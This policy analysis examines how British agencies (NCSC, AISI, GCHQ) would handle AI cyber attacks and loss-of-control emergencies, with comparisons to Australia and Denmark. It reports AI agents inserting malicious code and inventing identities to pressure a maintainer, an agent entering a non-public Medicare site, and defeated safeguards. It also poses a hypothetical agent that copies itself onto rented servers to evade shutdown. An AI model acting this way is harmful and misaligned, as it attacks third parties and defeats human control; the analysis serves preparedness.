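On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using AI agents with software that security firms had designed to test defences. The attackers ran this software on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or on commercial models, using access bought from illegal resellers.

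The rise had therefore begun two months before Horne launched the review. This may still be consistent with what officials said then about exploitation, because they were talking about the large number of newly discovered flaws, and the AI agents were mostly exploiting old ones. Good ordinary security could have prevented "nearly everything" the NCSC had seen. The agents were also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later versions might be quieter.

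AISI's research may explain the timing. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, it found in the summer that leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open models would have caught up with the April version of Mythos between August and November. It may not have held, because Mythos was an unusually large jump. The attackers also didn't need a model that good to find an old password. Still, any British plan that relies on a developer refusing to sell a dangerous model would probably have only a few months to work.

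The NCSC's staff were less certain about who would benefit from AI in the end. The annual review said that defenders had the "structural advantage", because they own their networks and can change them. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, thought that AI would help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences were not ready. Both could be right, but a long-term advantage would not help a company that fails in 2027.

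### AISI's hardest test

On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest range. The range represents the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had consulted the NCSC on a series of harder ranges, and this one had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model failed every time, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

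AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. But in February AISI had published an automated way of defeating even the best safeguards, and people who run an open model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. It also thought that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. This advice was more useful than April's because a company that already had its certificate could act on it.

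### Who does what

By December the two organisations had settled into a fairly clear division of work. AISI finds out what a model can do, and the NCSC tells people how to protect themselves and helps those who fail to. When AISI published its results in April, it referred readers to the NCSC's website for advice.

The NCSC and AISI also do research together. In 2025 they studied whether the methods for reporting software flaws would work for weaknesses in AI safeguards, and in the spring of 2026 they published advice on using advanced AI for defence. AISI has announced formal agreements with Google DeepMind and with Australia's AI safety institute, but its list of announcements includes no formal agreement or staff exchange with the NCSC. Two parts of the same government may not need a public agreement to work together, but they do need to know who takes charge in an emergency, and joint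 research doesn't settle that.

AISI's remit has changed more than the NCSC's. It began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Besides cyber security, it works on biological weapons, fraud and whether AI systems obey their operators. In October 2026 it began setting out the practices it thinks AI developers should follow. This takes it a little closer to setting standards, although it still works with the companies by agreement.

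The science department used to connect the NCSC and AISI. It was responsible for AI policy and AISI, and it ran the Government Cyber Coordination Centre with the NCSC. In June 2026 that centre was testing how advanced models could help defend government networks, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The reorganisation a month later separated AISI from cyber policy. The coordination centre presumably followed cyber policy, in which case it no longer shares a minister with AISI.

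In October the Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and the digital department jointly announced the government's new AI defences in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Responsibility for the work may be wider. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, Narayan said that Dan Jarvis, the security minister, would lead a government programme.

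### An incident with no attacker

AISI's incident in late July is the best British example of a model causing trouble without an attacker. During a routine test, AI agents tried to put malicious code into free software that other people used. They invented online identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it into accepting the code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters to see what they could do, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*.

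AISI handled the emergency itself. Its security team noticed unusual amounts of data leaving the test system, and researchers contained the incident within about an hour. According to Information Security Buzz, they worked with GitHub, the website where the agents had left traces, and told the people and businesses affected. AISI also promised an independent review by METR, an American research group, a sensible choice because AISI had caused the incident it was investigating.

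This went fairly well because AISI was watching its own equipment and knew it was running a dangerous test. Suppose a supermarket's ordering agent started inventing customers to pressure a supplier. The supplier would see an attack and might call the NCSC, while the supermarket would see a software fault and call whoever sold it the agent. AISI might recognise the behaviour at once, but it publishes research and test results and doesn't advertise an emergency line that the supermarket could call.

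AISI's expertise would be particularly useful for working out why the agent had done it and whether other copies would do the same. The NCSC's specialists are used to asking what a human intruder wants, which may be the wrong question here. But AISI's explanation of its own incident appeared on 23 October, almost three months after the event. If thousands of companies were using the same agent, they would have to decide whether to switch it off long before they had a similar explanation.

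Cyber Shield could also put the NCSC in an awkward position. If one of the new defensive agents mistook a hospital's pharmacy system for an intruder and blocked it, there would again be no attacker, and the NCSC would be advising the hospital on a failure in a network it had helped to build. AISI could investigate independently if this had been agreed beforehand.

### Evidence held by a company abroad

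In June an OpenAI agent got into a non-public part of a website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task, finding information on public spending on medicines, was harmless. The Australian government has no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. Bot Mutiny also reported that the government found out from an email.

If the same thing happened to an NHS website, the NCSC could see from the website's records which files the agent had opened, but not what instructions the agent had received or whether it was trying the same thing elsewhere. That evidence would probably be on OpenAI's computers in America. AISI would know whom to contact, because OpenAI and Anthropic already work with it on security. But AISI describes this work as voluntary, and an agreement to let AISI test a model doesn't necessarily cover records of what the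 model did for a customer.

A company in trouble might cooperate quickly, especially if it wanted to stop more damage, but its lawyers might want to read everything first. Ministers could reduce that delay by agreeing with each developer, before an emergency, which records it would hand over and to whom. AISI would be the natural recipient, provided the agreement let it pass the records straight to the NCSC.

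Such agreements would not help with many of the attacks that the NCSC reported in November. When criminals run an open model on their own servers, the developer has no record of what they asked it to do. GCHQ's ability to find out what is on those servers could then be more useful than any agreement with a developer. If the attackers had stolen access to a commercial model, the developer might well have the best evidence, and could also cut them off. The government would have to establish which kind of model the attackers were using before it knew whether the NCSC or AISI was better placed to get the evidence.

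### Findings that AISI can't publish

AISI's results are credible partly because it publishes how many times it ran a test and what the test left out. Publishing those details would be hard if a finding depended on secret intelligence.

Suppose GCHQ learned that a hostile state had found a way round the safeguards of a model that British banks were using. AISI could test the method and confirm that it worked, but publishing the result would reveal what GCHQ knew and show other attackers that the method existed. If AISI then published a favourable report on the same model that left out the finding, the banks would think the model was safer than AISI knew it to be.

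AISI could delay the report, though people might guess why. It would usually be better to tell the developer privately, get the safeguards repaired and publish afterwards, much as the NCSC does with ordinary software flaws. This wouldn't work for an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The NCSC might then have to tell banks to stop using the model without giving the full reason. It already had to give similar advice in December about the secret cryptography findings.

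### How the GCHQ link affects the warnings

The harshest public response to the annual review came from China. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times on the same day as the review, described the NCSC as "part of the GCHQ spy agency". It quoted Xiao Xinguang of Antiy, a Chinese security company, who dismissed the warning about China as grandstanding. He said Western countries wanted to keep their own ability to attack with AI while stopping others from building a deterrent.

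Xiao's description of the motive has some basis, because GCHQ helps to run offensive operations. Guo and Li also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency to use Mythos for such operations. None of this shows that the NCSC's forecasts are wrong. The NCSC mainly advised British organisations to fix their old systems, which would not stop China from building its own defences.

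Moving the NCSC out of GCHQ probably wouldn't have changed the article much. The article also used AISI's July incident as evidence against the West, although AISI is a civilian body and had itself disclosed the incident. Constantin's report also uses the words "part of the GCHQ spy agency", to introduce a straightforward account of the same forecasts.

The connection could do more harm in an emergency involving a Chinese model. AISI has tested several, and criminals can use them as easily as anyone else. If one started behaving dangerously in British companies, the people who understood it best might be in Beijing or Hangzhou. They would find it difficult to answer questions from GCHQ. Answering a civilian institute might be slightly easier, though even that is doubtful because AISI tested one Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with an American government body.

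At home, a software company might object to the NCSC's warnings for a different reason, that they promote government policy. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI thought that the annual review should not be used to announce such policy (Jarnecki (2025), in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*). In 2026 Horne used the launch to attack "tech on the cheap", shortly after the Budget had proposed consulting on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches caused by insecure products. A firm that might have to pay could reasonably call that advocacy. But the NCSC was making its case in public, and the proposal would affect British and American software companies far more than it would affect Chinese hackers.

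Outsiders also have trouble checking the forecasts. The NCSC's assessments draw on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, according to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. A factory owner who reads that an attack is "highly likely" can't tell how much of the judgement is based on intercepted messages and how much on newspaper articles. On 1 December the NCSC could point to a test that AISI had described in public, so the factory owner could read the description and decide whether his own network was any better defended than the one the models had broken into.

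## Proposed emergency powers over AI

In the AI incidents of 2026, British officials mostly had to rely on companies to cooperate. A group of MPs and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent British think tank, want ministers to be able to give orders to AI companies and data centres in an emergency. The government has rejected the most drastic proposal, a power to shut down data centres, but in October it proposed new powers over AI companies.

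### What the government has planned for

The head of MI5 has warned of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that may escape human oversight, according to the House of Lords Library. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues argued that governments could reduce this danger by preparing emergency procedures.

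In Britain, that preparation would normally start with the National Risk Register, the public version of the government's list of serious risks. In February 2026 the government received a parliamentary question about whether the next edition would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the government had also covered it in a separate analysis of medium- and long-term challenges, but he did not answer yes or no (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

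A chronic risk builds up over years, as the effects of an ageing population do. An acute risk is a sudden event, such as a flood, for which officials can describe a plausible bad case and plan for it. Some harm from AI may well be chronic, such as the gradual loss of a town's office jobs. But an AI agent that escaped its developer's control would be an acute problem within hours.

Jarvis added that the science department's own AI risk register did include loss of control. The register presumably moved to the Cabinet Office with AI strategy in July, which should make it easier for officials to turn a register entry into a scenario for emergency planners.

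In March, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, answered a separate question on how the government was coordinating departments' preparations for loss of control. He described research (also in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). AISI was studying whether models could evade human control and how likely they were to act against people's intentions. Its Alignment Project was distributing up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. This research is useful, but it doesn't establish whom a duty official should contact in an emergency.

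Neither minister said which department would lead in a loss-of-control emergency or mentioned an exercise to prepare for one. They may have had plans they preferred not to publish, but in October Narayan described the government's work on plans for harmful AI agents as "the first steps", which suggests the plans were not far advanced. The large home defence exercise due in 2027 will test the response to hybrid attacks, so its scenario will presumably involve an enemy rather than a loss of control over AI.

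### The think tank's proposals

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Preparing for AI security incidents* in September 2025. According to Gevao's summary, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, published by the law firm Burges Salmon, the paper argued that ministers lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and were relying on voluntary commitments that were "imperfect and fragile".

The centre based its plan on Britain's approach to biological security. The government would find out about threats from the most advanced models early enough to plan for them, and work with companies to manage known threats. Leading AI companies would take part in regular tests of the national response.

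In an emergency, ministers could make AI companies hand over information, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. If an agent got into an NHS website, for example, its developer would have to tell the government, and ministers could demand the agent's instructions and order the developer to suspend it.

The case for compulsory reporting seems strong. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed their agents' misbehaviour in the summer of 2026, and the consultancy Public Digital praised them for it in *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026). But these are large organisations that want a reputation for taking safety seriously, and a start-up about to run out of money has much less reason to report that its only product has escaped.

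Restricting access to a model would be harder to do well. If hospital staff used the model to write discharge letters, the restriction would stop that work too. Ministers would need to know who depended on the model before restricting access, and incident reports wouldn't contain that information.

The centre intended its proposals for an AI bill that the government was thought to be preparing. MPs who wanted emergency powers sooner turned to a bill already in Parliament.

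### The data-centre shutdown amendment

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the security rules for essential services and extend them to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run most online services. Ministers proposed that Ofcom, the communications regulator, should supervise medium and large data centres that serve other companies, and very large ones that serve only their owners (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026)).

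Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would add a last-resort power to shut down data centres. Newspapers called this power a "kill switch". Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* campaign, which calls for stricter regulation of AI. Eleven other MPs supported it, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru.

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. In British law, "the Secretary of State" can mean any Secretary of State, but the job would probably fall to the digital and culture secretary, who is responsible for cyber policy.

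The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- there is a security or operational compromise to a relevant computer network or system;
- an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused it or contributed to it;
- the compromise is reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

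"Reasonable grounds" is a fairly low standard, which makes sense for a decision the minister might have to make within minutes. But the minister would not have to consult the NCSC or AISI first, though either would know much more than a culture secretary about whether an AI system was responsible.

The minister would have to give Parliament a report within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, hold regular exercises and provide a secure way for the minister to contact them. After a shutdown they would have to report on the incident and fix its causes before reopening. An operator that broke these rules would commit an offence.

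If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing this offence, or was about to, officials could themselves close the premises or turn off the systems. The operator could then appeal to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation. An operator that obeyed the original order would have no such right under the text, although it could probably seek judicial review. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would get as much notice as possible, but the text requires only a written explanation after officials have acted.

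### What the amendment would leave out

Sobel told MPs in June that the power would cover AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies*, 2026). He said ministers could use it when there was enough evidence that something would go wrong.

The text doesn't clearly do either of these things. A compromise has to exist before the minister can act. "Used or deployed" here means that the AI system is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to the operators of essential services. A dangerous model still in training would probably meet neither condition. Superintelligence appears only in a list of possible causes of emergencies that ministers would have to report on every six months, although ControlAI presents this as a legal definition.

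Sobel has separately called for a global ban on superintelligent AI. In a speech reported by Pinsent Masons, he described it as capable of copying itself and "resisting attempts to shut it down". If he is right, the best time to use the switch would be before anyone released the system, but the amendment does not seem to allow that.

### Objections to a shutdown power

The Commons did not add Sobel's amendment to the bill. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the Lords, and the government rejected it. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which draws on the BBC.

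This argument works well against attempts to keep a dangerous model out of the country, but it is less convincing when an attack is already running on servers in London. The attackers might move to servers in Frankfurt, but that would take time, and a water company could use a few hours without attacks to change its passwords.

A shutdown might also do more harm than the AI system does. Most of Britain's data centres are in and around London, and one building can hold both a criminal's rented server and a hospital's patient records. The minister could shut down only the AI system, but early in an emergency nobody may know which machines it is using.

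The switch would be an attractive target. A hostile state that broke into the minister's secure line might be able to close British data centres without using any AI. During the Commons debate on 16 June, MPs worried about kill switches hidden in Chinese-made components, and one said that Norway and Denmark had discovered them in hundreds of imported buses (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)).

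Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the power but said in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that other countries and their companies could already shut down British services because Britain relies on foreign technology. His concern is reasonable, although Civo competes with those companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told MPs in the June debate that Amazon and Microsoft had 70 to 80% of the public cloud market. She also said that the US government had recently withdrawn foreigners' access to one of Anthropic's models.

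MPs voted by 255 to 77 against using the bill to make the government publish a strategy on foreign interference and dependence on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

### The government's own clause

On 19 October ministers tabled their own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would consult industry and set the details through secondary legislation.

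*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article, describes what seems to be the same clause in much broader terms. Smith writes that ministers could inspect AI companies, test their systems, make developers test their own models and penalise those that refused. A foreign developer could come under the law as a "critical supplier" if, for example, a British energy company used its model.

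Smith's strongest complaint is that the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which she expected to leave Parliament only one real opportunity to examine it. She also worries that regulation will discourage companies from releasing models in Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. A delay could hurt British defenders if attackers already had the new model, but a power to inspect a dangerous model before an emergency might be worth some delay.

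The clause is mainly about finding and preventing problems, so it would not replace Sobel's switch. Part 4 of the bill might come closer. It would let ministers give directions to regulated companies in the interests of national security, and they might be able to use this power to make a large data centre disconnect a customer. Ministers would normally lay copies of their directions before Parliament, but could make an exception for national security (TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). Sobel's seven-day report has no such exception.

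The bill finished its Commons stages in June and had nearly finished its Lords stages by late October. Ministers would still need to write the detailed rules, and regulators are not expected to enforce them before 2028. So in December 2026 an official dealing with a runaway agent would almost certainly have had to rely on older powers.

### The powers ministers already have

Sobel told MPs there was "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre, but ministers do have two slower options. Emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act could order a shutdown if the threat, for example to health services or communications, was serious and urgent enough. The Communications Act 2003 also lets a minister tell Ofcom to suspend a telephone or internet provider to protect public safety or national security. Suspension could cut a data centre off from the network,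 but the power might not cover a company that only rents out servers.

The Cabinet Office has to review the Civil Contingencies Act's planning regulations every five years. Its 2022 review was published before ChatGPT was released, and the next is due by 2027. The Act lists telephone companies among its Category 2 responders but does not name AI developers or data centres.

The review would be a good opportunity to consider adding the largest data centres. This would be much less drastic than a kill switch and might be useful more often. Planners would at least know whom to call at a data centre at any hour, though they would have no power to make staff there switch off a machine.

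### An agent on rented servers

Suppose a small company in Toronto is testing an AI agent that manages computer networks. One Thursday night the agent copies itself, including the model it runs on, to servers it has rented from six British hosting firms with the company's money. The company tries to switch the agent off but can't reach the copies. Nobody is directing them. They haven't stopped any service yet, but they keep renting more servers, and some have started guessing passwords at a water company.

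| Need | Who could act under present law | Who would have to ask whom | What the proposals would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The hosting firms, the NCSC with their consent, and AISI | The NCSC would ask the firms for records; AISI would ask the developer | The developer might have to report the incident and hand over information |
| Shutdown | Each hosting firm, on its own servers | The NCSC would ask all six firms; ministers could try emergency regulations if one refused | A minister might be able to order a shutdown |
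| Public warning | The NCSC and ministers | Officials might need the developer's permission to publish what it had told them | Officials might learn the facts sooner |
| Troops | The armed forces, after a Defence minister's approval | The lead department would ask the Ministry of Defence | Very little |

The hosting firms could check their own records at once, but each would see only the copies on its own machines. The developer would know how it had built the agent and what task it had set, but AISI would have to ask for that information. If the company had never worked with AISI, the request would be an unexpected call from a foreign government late in the evening. GCHQ could also ask the Foreign Secretary for a warrant to get into the servers, and a judicial commissioner would normally have to approve it. GCHQ might not need a warrant if all six firms were cooperating.

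The think tank's proposals would turn AISI's request into an order, although Britain would probably need Canadian help to enforce it. MPs have also debated requiring the national team that receives cyber incident reports to send AISI technical details of incidents involving machine learning. GCHQ performs that team's role through the NCSC, so the requirement would help the two bodies coordinate. But the amendment recorded by Westminster Brief would allow 72 hours to send the details, which is a long time when the agent is renting new servers every hour.

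Shutting down the copies might need no special power, because a hosting firm's contract will usually let it suspend a customer who is attacking somebody. But the firms would have to act at the same time. If five of them closed the accounts at midnight and a sixth waited until morning, the remaining copies would have several hours to move. The NCSC could suggest a time but could not require the firms to keep to it.

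Suppose the sixth firm refuses because the customer has paid and the firm doesn't believe the story. The police could apply for a warrant to seize the servers. They would need grounds to believe that someone had committed an offence, and it is not obvious who that would be when a program guesses passwords without anyone's instructions. Emergency regulations would avoid that question, but ministers would have to decide that the threat to the water supply was serious enough, and lawyers would have to draft the regulations overnight.

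The power Sobel proposed might not apply here, although this looks like exactly the kind of case he had in mind. The Toronto company was still testing the agent, so had not made it available to the public or to essential services. The copies may not have compromised anything either, if they have only guessed passwords incorrectly. Breaking into the water company would count as a compromise, but the agent would still not have been made available. A direction under Part 4 of the bill might work better, provided the servers were in a data centre large enough for the bill to cover.

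A British order would not reach copies of the AI that had already moved to Germany, so ministers would have to ask the German authorities or hosting firms there for help. The government's objection to the kill switch is strongest in this case.

The government can warn the public without a new law. The NCSC could publish advice within the hour, and a minister, probably from the Cabinet Office at first, could go on the radio. Hosting firms around the world would need to know how to recognise servers rented by the agent, but an agent with internet access could read any published advice and change its behaviour. It would be sensible to tell the firms privately and publish the details after they had closed the accounts. The water company should be told straight away.

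Compulsory incident reporting could make the biggest difference to that warning. If the developer had to tell the British government as soon as it lost control of copies on British servers, the NCSC could start phoning hosting firms that night. Without that rule, the developer might spend Friday trying to fix the problem quietly, and the first call could come from a puzzled engineer at a hosting firm.

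Soldiers would have little to do on Thursday night. A data centre's own technicians know which machine to unplug, and someone sent to help them might disconnect the hospital's machine by mistake. If the copies got into the water company's controls, the environment department could ask for military cyber specialists through the usual procedure, which none of the proposals would change. Sobel's text would let the minister designate a person to close premises and turn off systems. In theory that person could be an army officer, though a police officer with an engineer would be a more obvious choice.

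The armed forces might be more useful after a clumsy shutdown. If ministers closed a whole data centre to stop the copies and local pharmacies lost their ordering system, the health department could ask for military drivers to deliver medicines.

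## Denmark and Australia move their cyber centres in opposite directions

The NCSC has been part of GCHQ since it opened in 2016. Australia's cyber centre began as teams that shared a building but kept their separate employers, much like the plan that British ministers rejected. It became part of the country's signals intelligence agency in 2018. Denmark's centre began inside an intelligence service, but in 2024 Denmark decided to move much of it to a new civilian ministry.

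Canada and New Zealand keep their cyber centres inside signals intelligence agencies, while France's centre reports to the Prime Minister's office and the main American one is in the Department of Homeland Security. Australia and Denmark make a better comparison with Britain because both governments had experience of one arrangement before they chose another.

### Australia's shared building

The agency now called the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) opened a cyber operations centre in January 2010. The Australian Cyber Security Centre replaced it in November 2014. *Intelligence Services Amendment (Establishment of the Australian Signals Directorate) Bill 2018* (Barker, 2018), a briefing for the Australian Parliament, lists six bodies that contributed to the new centre, including ASD, the federal police and ASIO, the domestic security service. The Attorney-General and the Defence Minister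 shared responsibility for the centre.

Australia's centre started in ASIO's high-security headquarters in Canberra. Companies complained that the building was hard to get into, and the centre was running out of space, so the government moved it to a business park, according to iTnews' *MacGibbon to lead Australian Cyber Security Centre*.

The bigger change followed the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2017 Independent Intelligence Review* (2017), which called for one person to answer to the government for cyber security and one minister to have the main responsibility for it. The review argued that the centre needed a "seamless connection" to ASD, which had most of the government's expertise and useful links with foreign agencies. It also noted that state attackers were getting harder to tell from criminals, and said ASD should be able to move its scarce specialists to where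 they were most needed. That flexibility would be useful in an AI emergency whose cause was still unclear.

These reasons are close to Britain's for choosing GCHQ, and the reviewers cited the NCSC as a comparable arrangement. Sir Iain Lobban, who had run GCHQ until 2014, advised them, so Australia's decision is weaker as independent support for Britain's. The NCSC had also been open for only about eight months when the reviewers reported, too short a time to show how well it worked.

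The Australian government accepted the proposal in July 2017. The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD) *ASD Corporate Plan 2018-19* records that Parliament passed the necessary law on 28 March 2018 and that ASD became a separate statutory agency on 1 July. The cyber centre joined it that month. The national computer emergency response team was to move across from the Attorney-General's Department. The reviewers wanted police officers and others on loan to the centre to keep their legal powers and access to their home agencies' data.

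Australia followed Britain only in part, and its cyber centre is closer to the military than the NCSC is. ASD left the Department of Defence but still answers to the Defence Minister, and the reviewers wanted a senior military officer as its principal deputy. They knew that GCHQ came under the Foreign Office, but thought ASD's work for the armed forces was too important to move it out of the defence portfolio. If attackers hit Australian hospitals during a military operation overseas, the Defence Minister would be responsible for an agency that both the hospitals and the forces needed.

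The Strategist's *The intelligence review* (2017) described the proposals as potentially helpful but not a fix for every problem in a system under heavy strain.

### Why companies told ASD less

By 2024 ASD was worried about how little companies were telling it, and it told Parliament that the "frequency and richness" of the incident data it received had declined, according to iTnews' *ASD sees "frequency, richness" of cyber info sharing fall away*. Cyber Daily quotes ASD's explanation that companies, particularly critical infrastructure operators, were increasingly checking what the rules required before reporting anything. Stephanie Crowe, a senior ASD official, also told a parliamentary inquiry that fewer companies were coming forward voluntarily. InnovationAus' *Falloff in cyber reports as businesses lawyer up* links this to the growing use of lawyers.

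A cautious lawyer can do a lot of harm by delaying a company's report of a fast attack. If AI agents are using the same flaw against 40 water companies, the first company's report could protect the other 39, but only if it arrives that day.

The decline is weak evidence against putting the centre inside ASD. It came roughly six years after the move, and companies would fear regulators whichever agency ran the centre. However, ASD had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that didn't involve its own reputation, and it was asking Parliament for a new law at the time.

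### What the limited use rule protects

Australia responded with the "limited use" rule in the *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Act 2024*, which came into force on 30 November 2024. The rule covers information about an actual or possible cyber incident that the affected organisation gives ASD voluntarily, or that ASD collects with the organisation's consent. A separate rule applies to the government's National Cyber Security Coordinator.

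Suppose a hospital tells ASD that intruders got in because nobody had changed a password since 2019. ASD can use this to help the hospital and warn others. But neither ASD nor any government body it shares the information with may use it to investigate or penalise the hospital for breaking a civil or regulatory rule. The information is also generally inadmissible as evidence against the hospital, even in most criminal cases, and nobody can force ASD's staff to testify about it.

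The protection has several gaps:

- It doesn't cover information that the law already required the hospital to report, or that is lawfully public.
- Coroners and royal commissions can still use the information.
- Investigators may use it to look into a suspected crime by the hospital, although prosecutors would normally need other evidence in court.
- Regulators can still use their own powers to demand the same facts from the hospital.

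Australian Signals Directorate (2024) therefore stresses that the rule is not a "safe harbour" from legal liability. A hospital can still be fined for negligence, but it shouldn't be fined because it called for help.

The Act does much less for a company that fears intelligence agencies will use what it reports. It expressly allows ASD to pass the information on for the work of ASIO, the foreign intelligence service and other intelligence agencies, as well as for any of ASD's own functions. An AI developer that reported a way round its model's safeguards might well qualify for protection, because the Act covers the discovery of unexpected flaws that attackers could exploit, but ASD could still pass the details on for intelligence work.

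### Britain's nearest equivalent

British companies have had the same worry about regulators. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says they used to be reluctant to consult the NCSC in case it told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

In September 2023 the NCSC and the ICO signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (ICO, 2023), in which the NCSC promises not to give the ICO information from an organisation it is helping with an incident unless that organisation agrees. The ICO also indicated that working with the NCSC might reduce an organisation's fine, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO encourages organizations to cooperate with NCSC*.

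This addresses much of the same fear, but it is a promise between two public bodies, not an Act of Parliament, so it can't stop a court from admitting evidence. It also involves only one regulator, and an electricity company with intruders in its control network may worry more about the energy regulator.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add some legal limits on sharing information. DSIT's *Information sharing* (2025) explains that anyone who received information under the security rules for essential services would need the consent of any business identifiable from it before passing it on for an unrelated purpose. But these limits apply to information that moves between regulators and other public bodies under those rules, and don't obviously cover what a carmaker or an AI developer chooses to tell the NCSC over the phone.

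### Denmark's centre inside military intelligence

Denmark's Centre for Cyber Security opened in December 2012 as part of the Danish Defence Intelligence Service (FE in Danish). Unlike GCHQ, FE is a military intelligence service under the Defence Ministry, so Danish objections to the centre could be about the military, secrecy or both.

According to Forsvarsministeriet's *Analyse af forankringen af CFCS' virksomhedsrettede indsats* (2023), the ministry chose FE for its intelligence access and specialist skills, and to avoid building the same capability twice. Critics soon objected to the choice. Institut for Menneskerettigheder (2019), Denmark's human rights institute, complained that only ministry guidance governed what the centre could pass to FE's intelligence staff.

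In 2021 the political parties behind Denmark's defence agreement asked the ministry whether part of the centre's work with companies should move to a civilian unit. The ministry consulted business organisations, which generally wanted more openness and faster declassification. Several said that companies were reluctant to share data with an intelligence service, yet most still wanted the centre's advice to draw on intelligence. One blamed the centre's culture rather than its location. Another said that cases then in the news about FE made some companies unwilling to be associated with the centre.

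Some of the distrust arose because the Danish centre also supervised security in the telecommunications industry. It offered companies sensors to detect attacks on their networks, but some telecoms firms hesitated to install them because the centre would receive the data and could also penalise them. Britain doesn't have this problem because the NCSC isn't a regulator. Its founders refused to make it one partly to avoid this kind of distrust.

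FE could share intelligence with the centre freely, but the centre could pass sensor data to the rest of FE only in special cases. This restriction addressed the fear of spies, which Australia's law does not address. The centre said nobody had broken the rule, but companies still worried, which suggests that a restriction does little for trust if the people it protects can't see it working.

FE argued strongly against a move. It said another authority would certainly not get the same access to intelligence, because foreign services needed to know their secrets would stay within FE. FE stood to lose staff and work, but it was in the best position to know what its partners would accept.

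The ministry considered leaving the centre alone or moving its work with companies elsewhere within the ministry's responsibilities, but did not choose between the two. It thought a move could improve trust, but would split a small group of experts and leave neither body with a full picture of the attacks. It added that most of the staff would move too and might bring the old culture with them. The ministry cited the NCSC as proof that a centre could win companies' trust while remaining part of its intelligence agency.

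### What moved and what stayed

The Danish government went further than either option. A royal resolution of 29 August 2024 gave much of the centre's work to a new Ministry for Resilience and Preparedness, outside the Defence Ministry. Schack Pedersen (2025), the minister in charge, listed the changes for Parliament in *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 3 fra Folketingets Forsvars-, Samfundssikkerheds- og Beredskabsudvalg*. By then a new civilian agency, Styrelsen for Samfundssikkerhed, was doing the transferred work.

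| Task | Who has it now |
|---|---|
| Acting as the national IT security authority | New ministry |
| Security and emergency planning for telecommunications | New ministry |
| Cyber security standards and the EU's updated security rules, NIS 2 | New ministry |
| Approving computer systems for classified information | New ministry |
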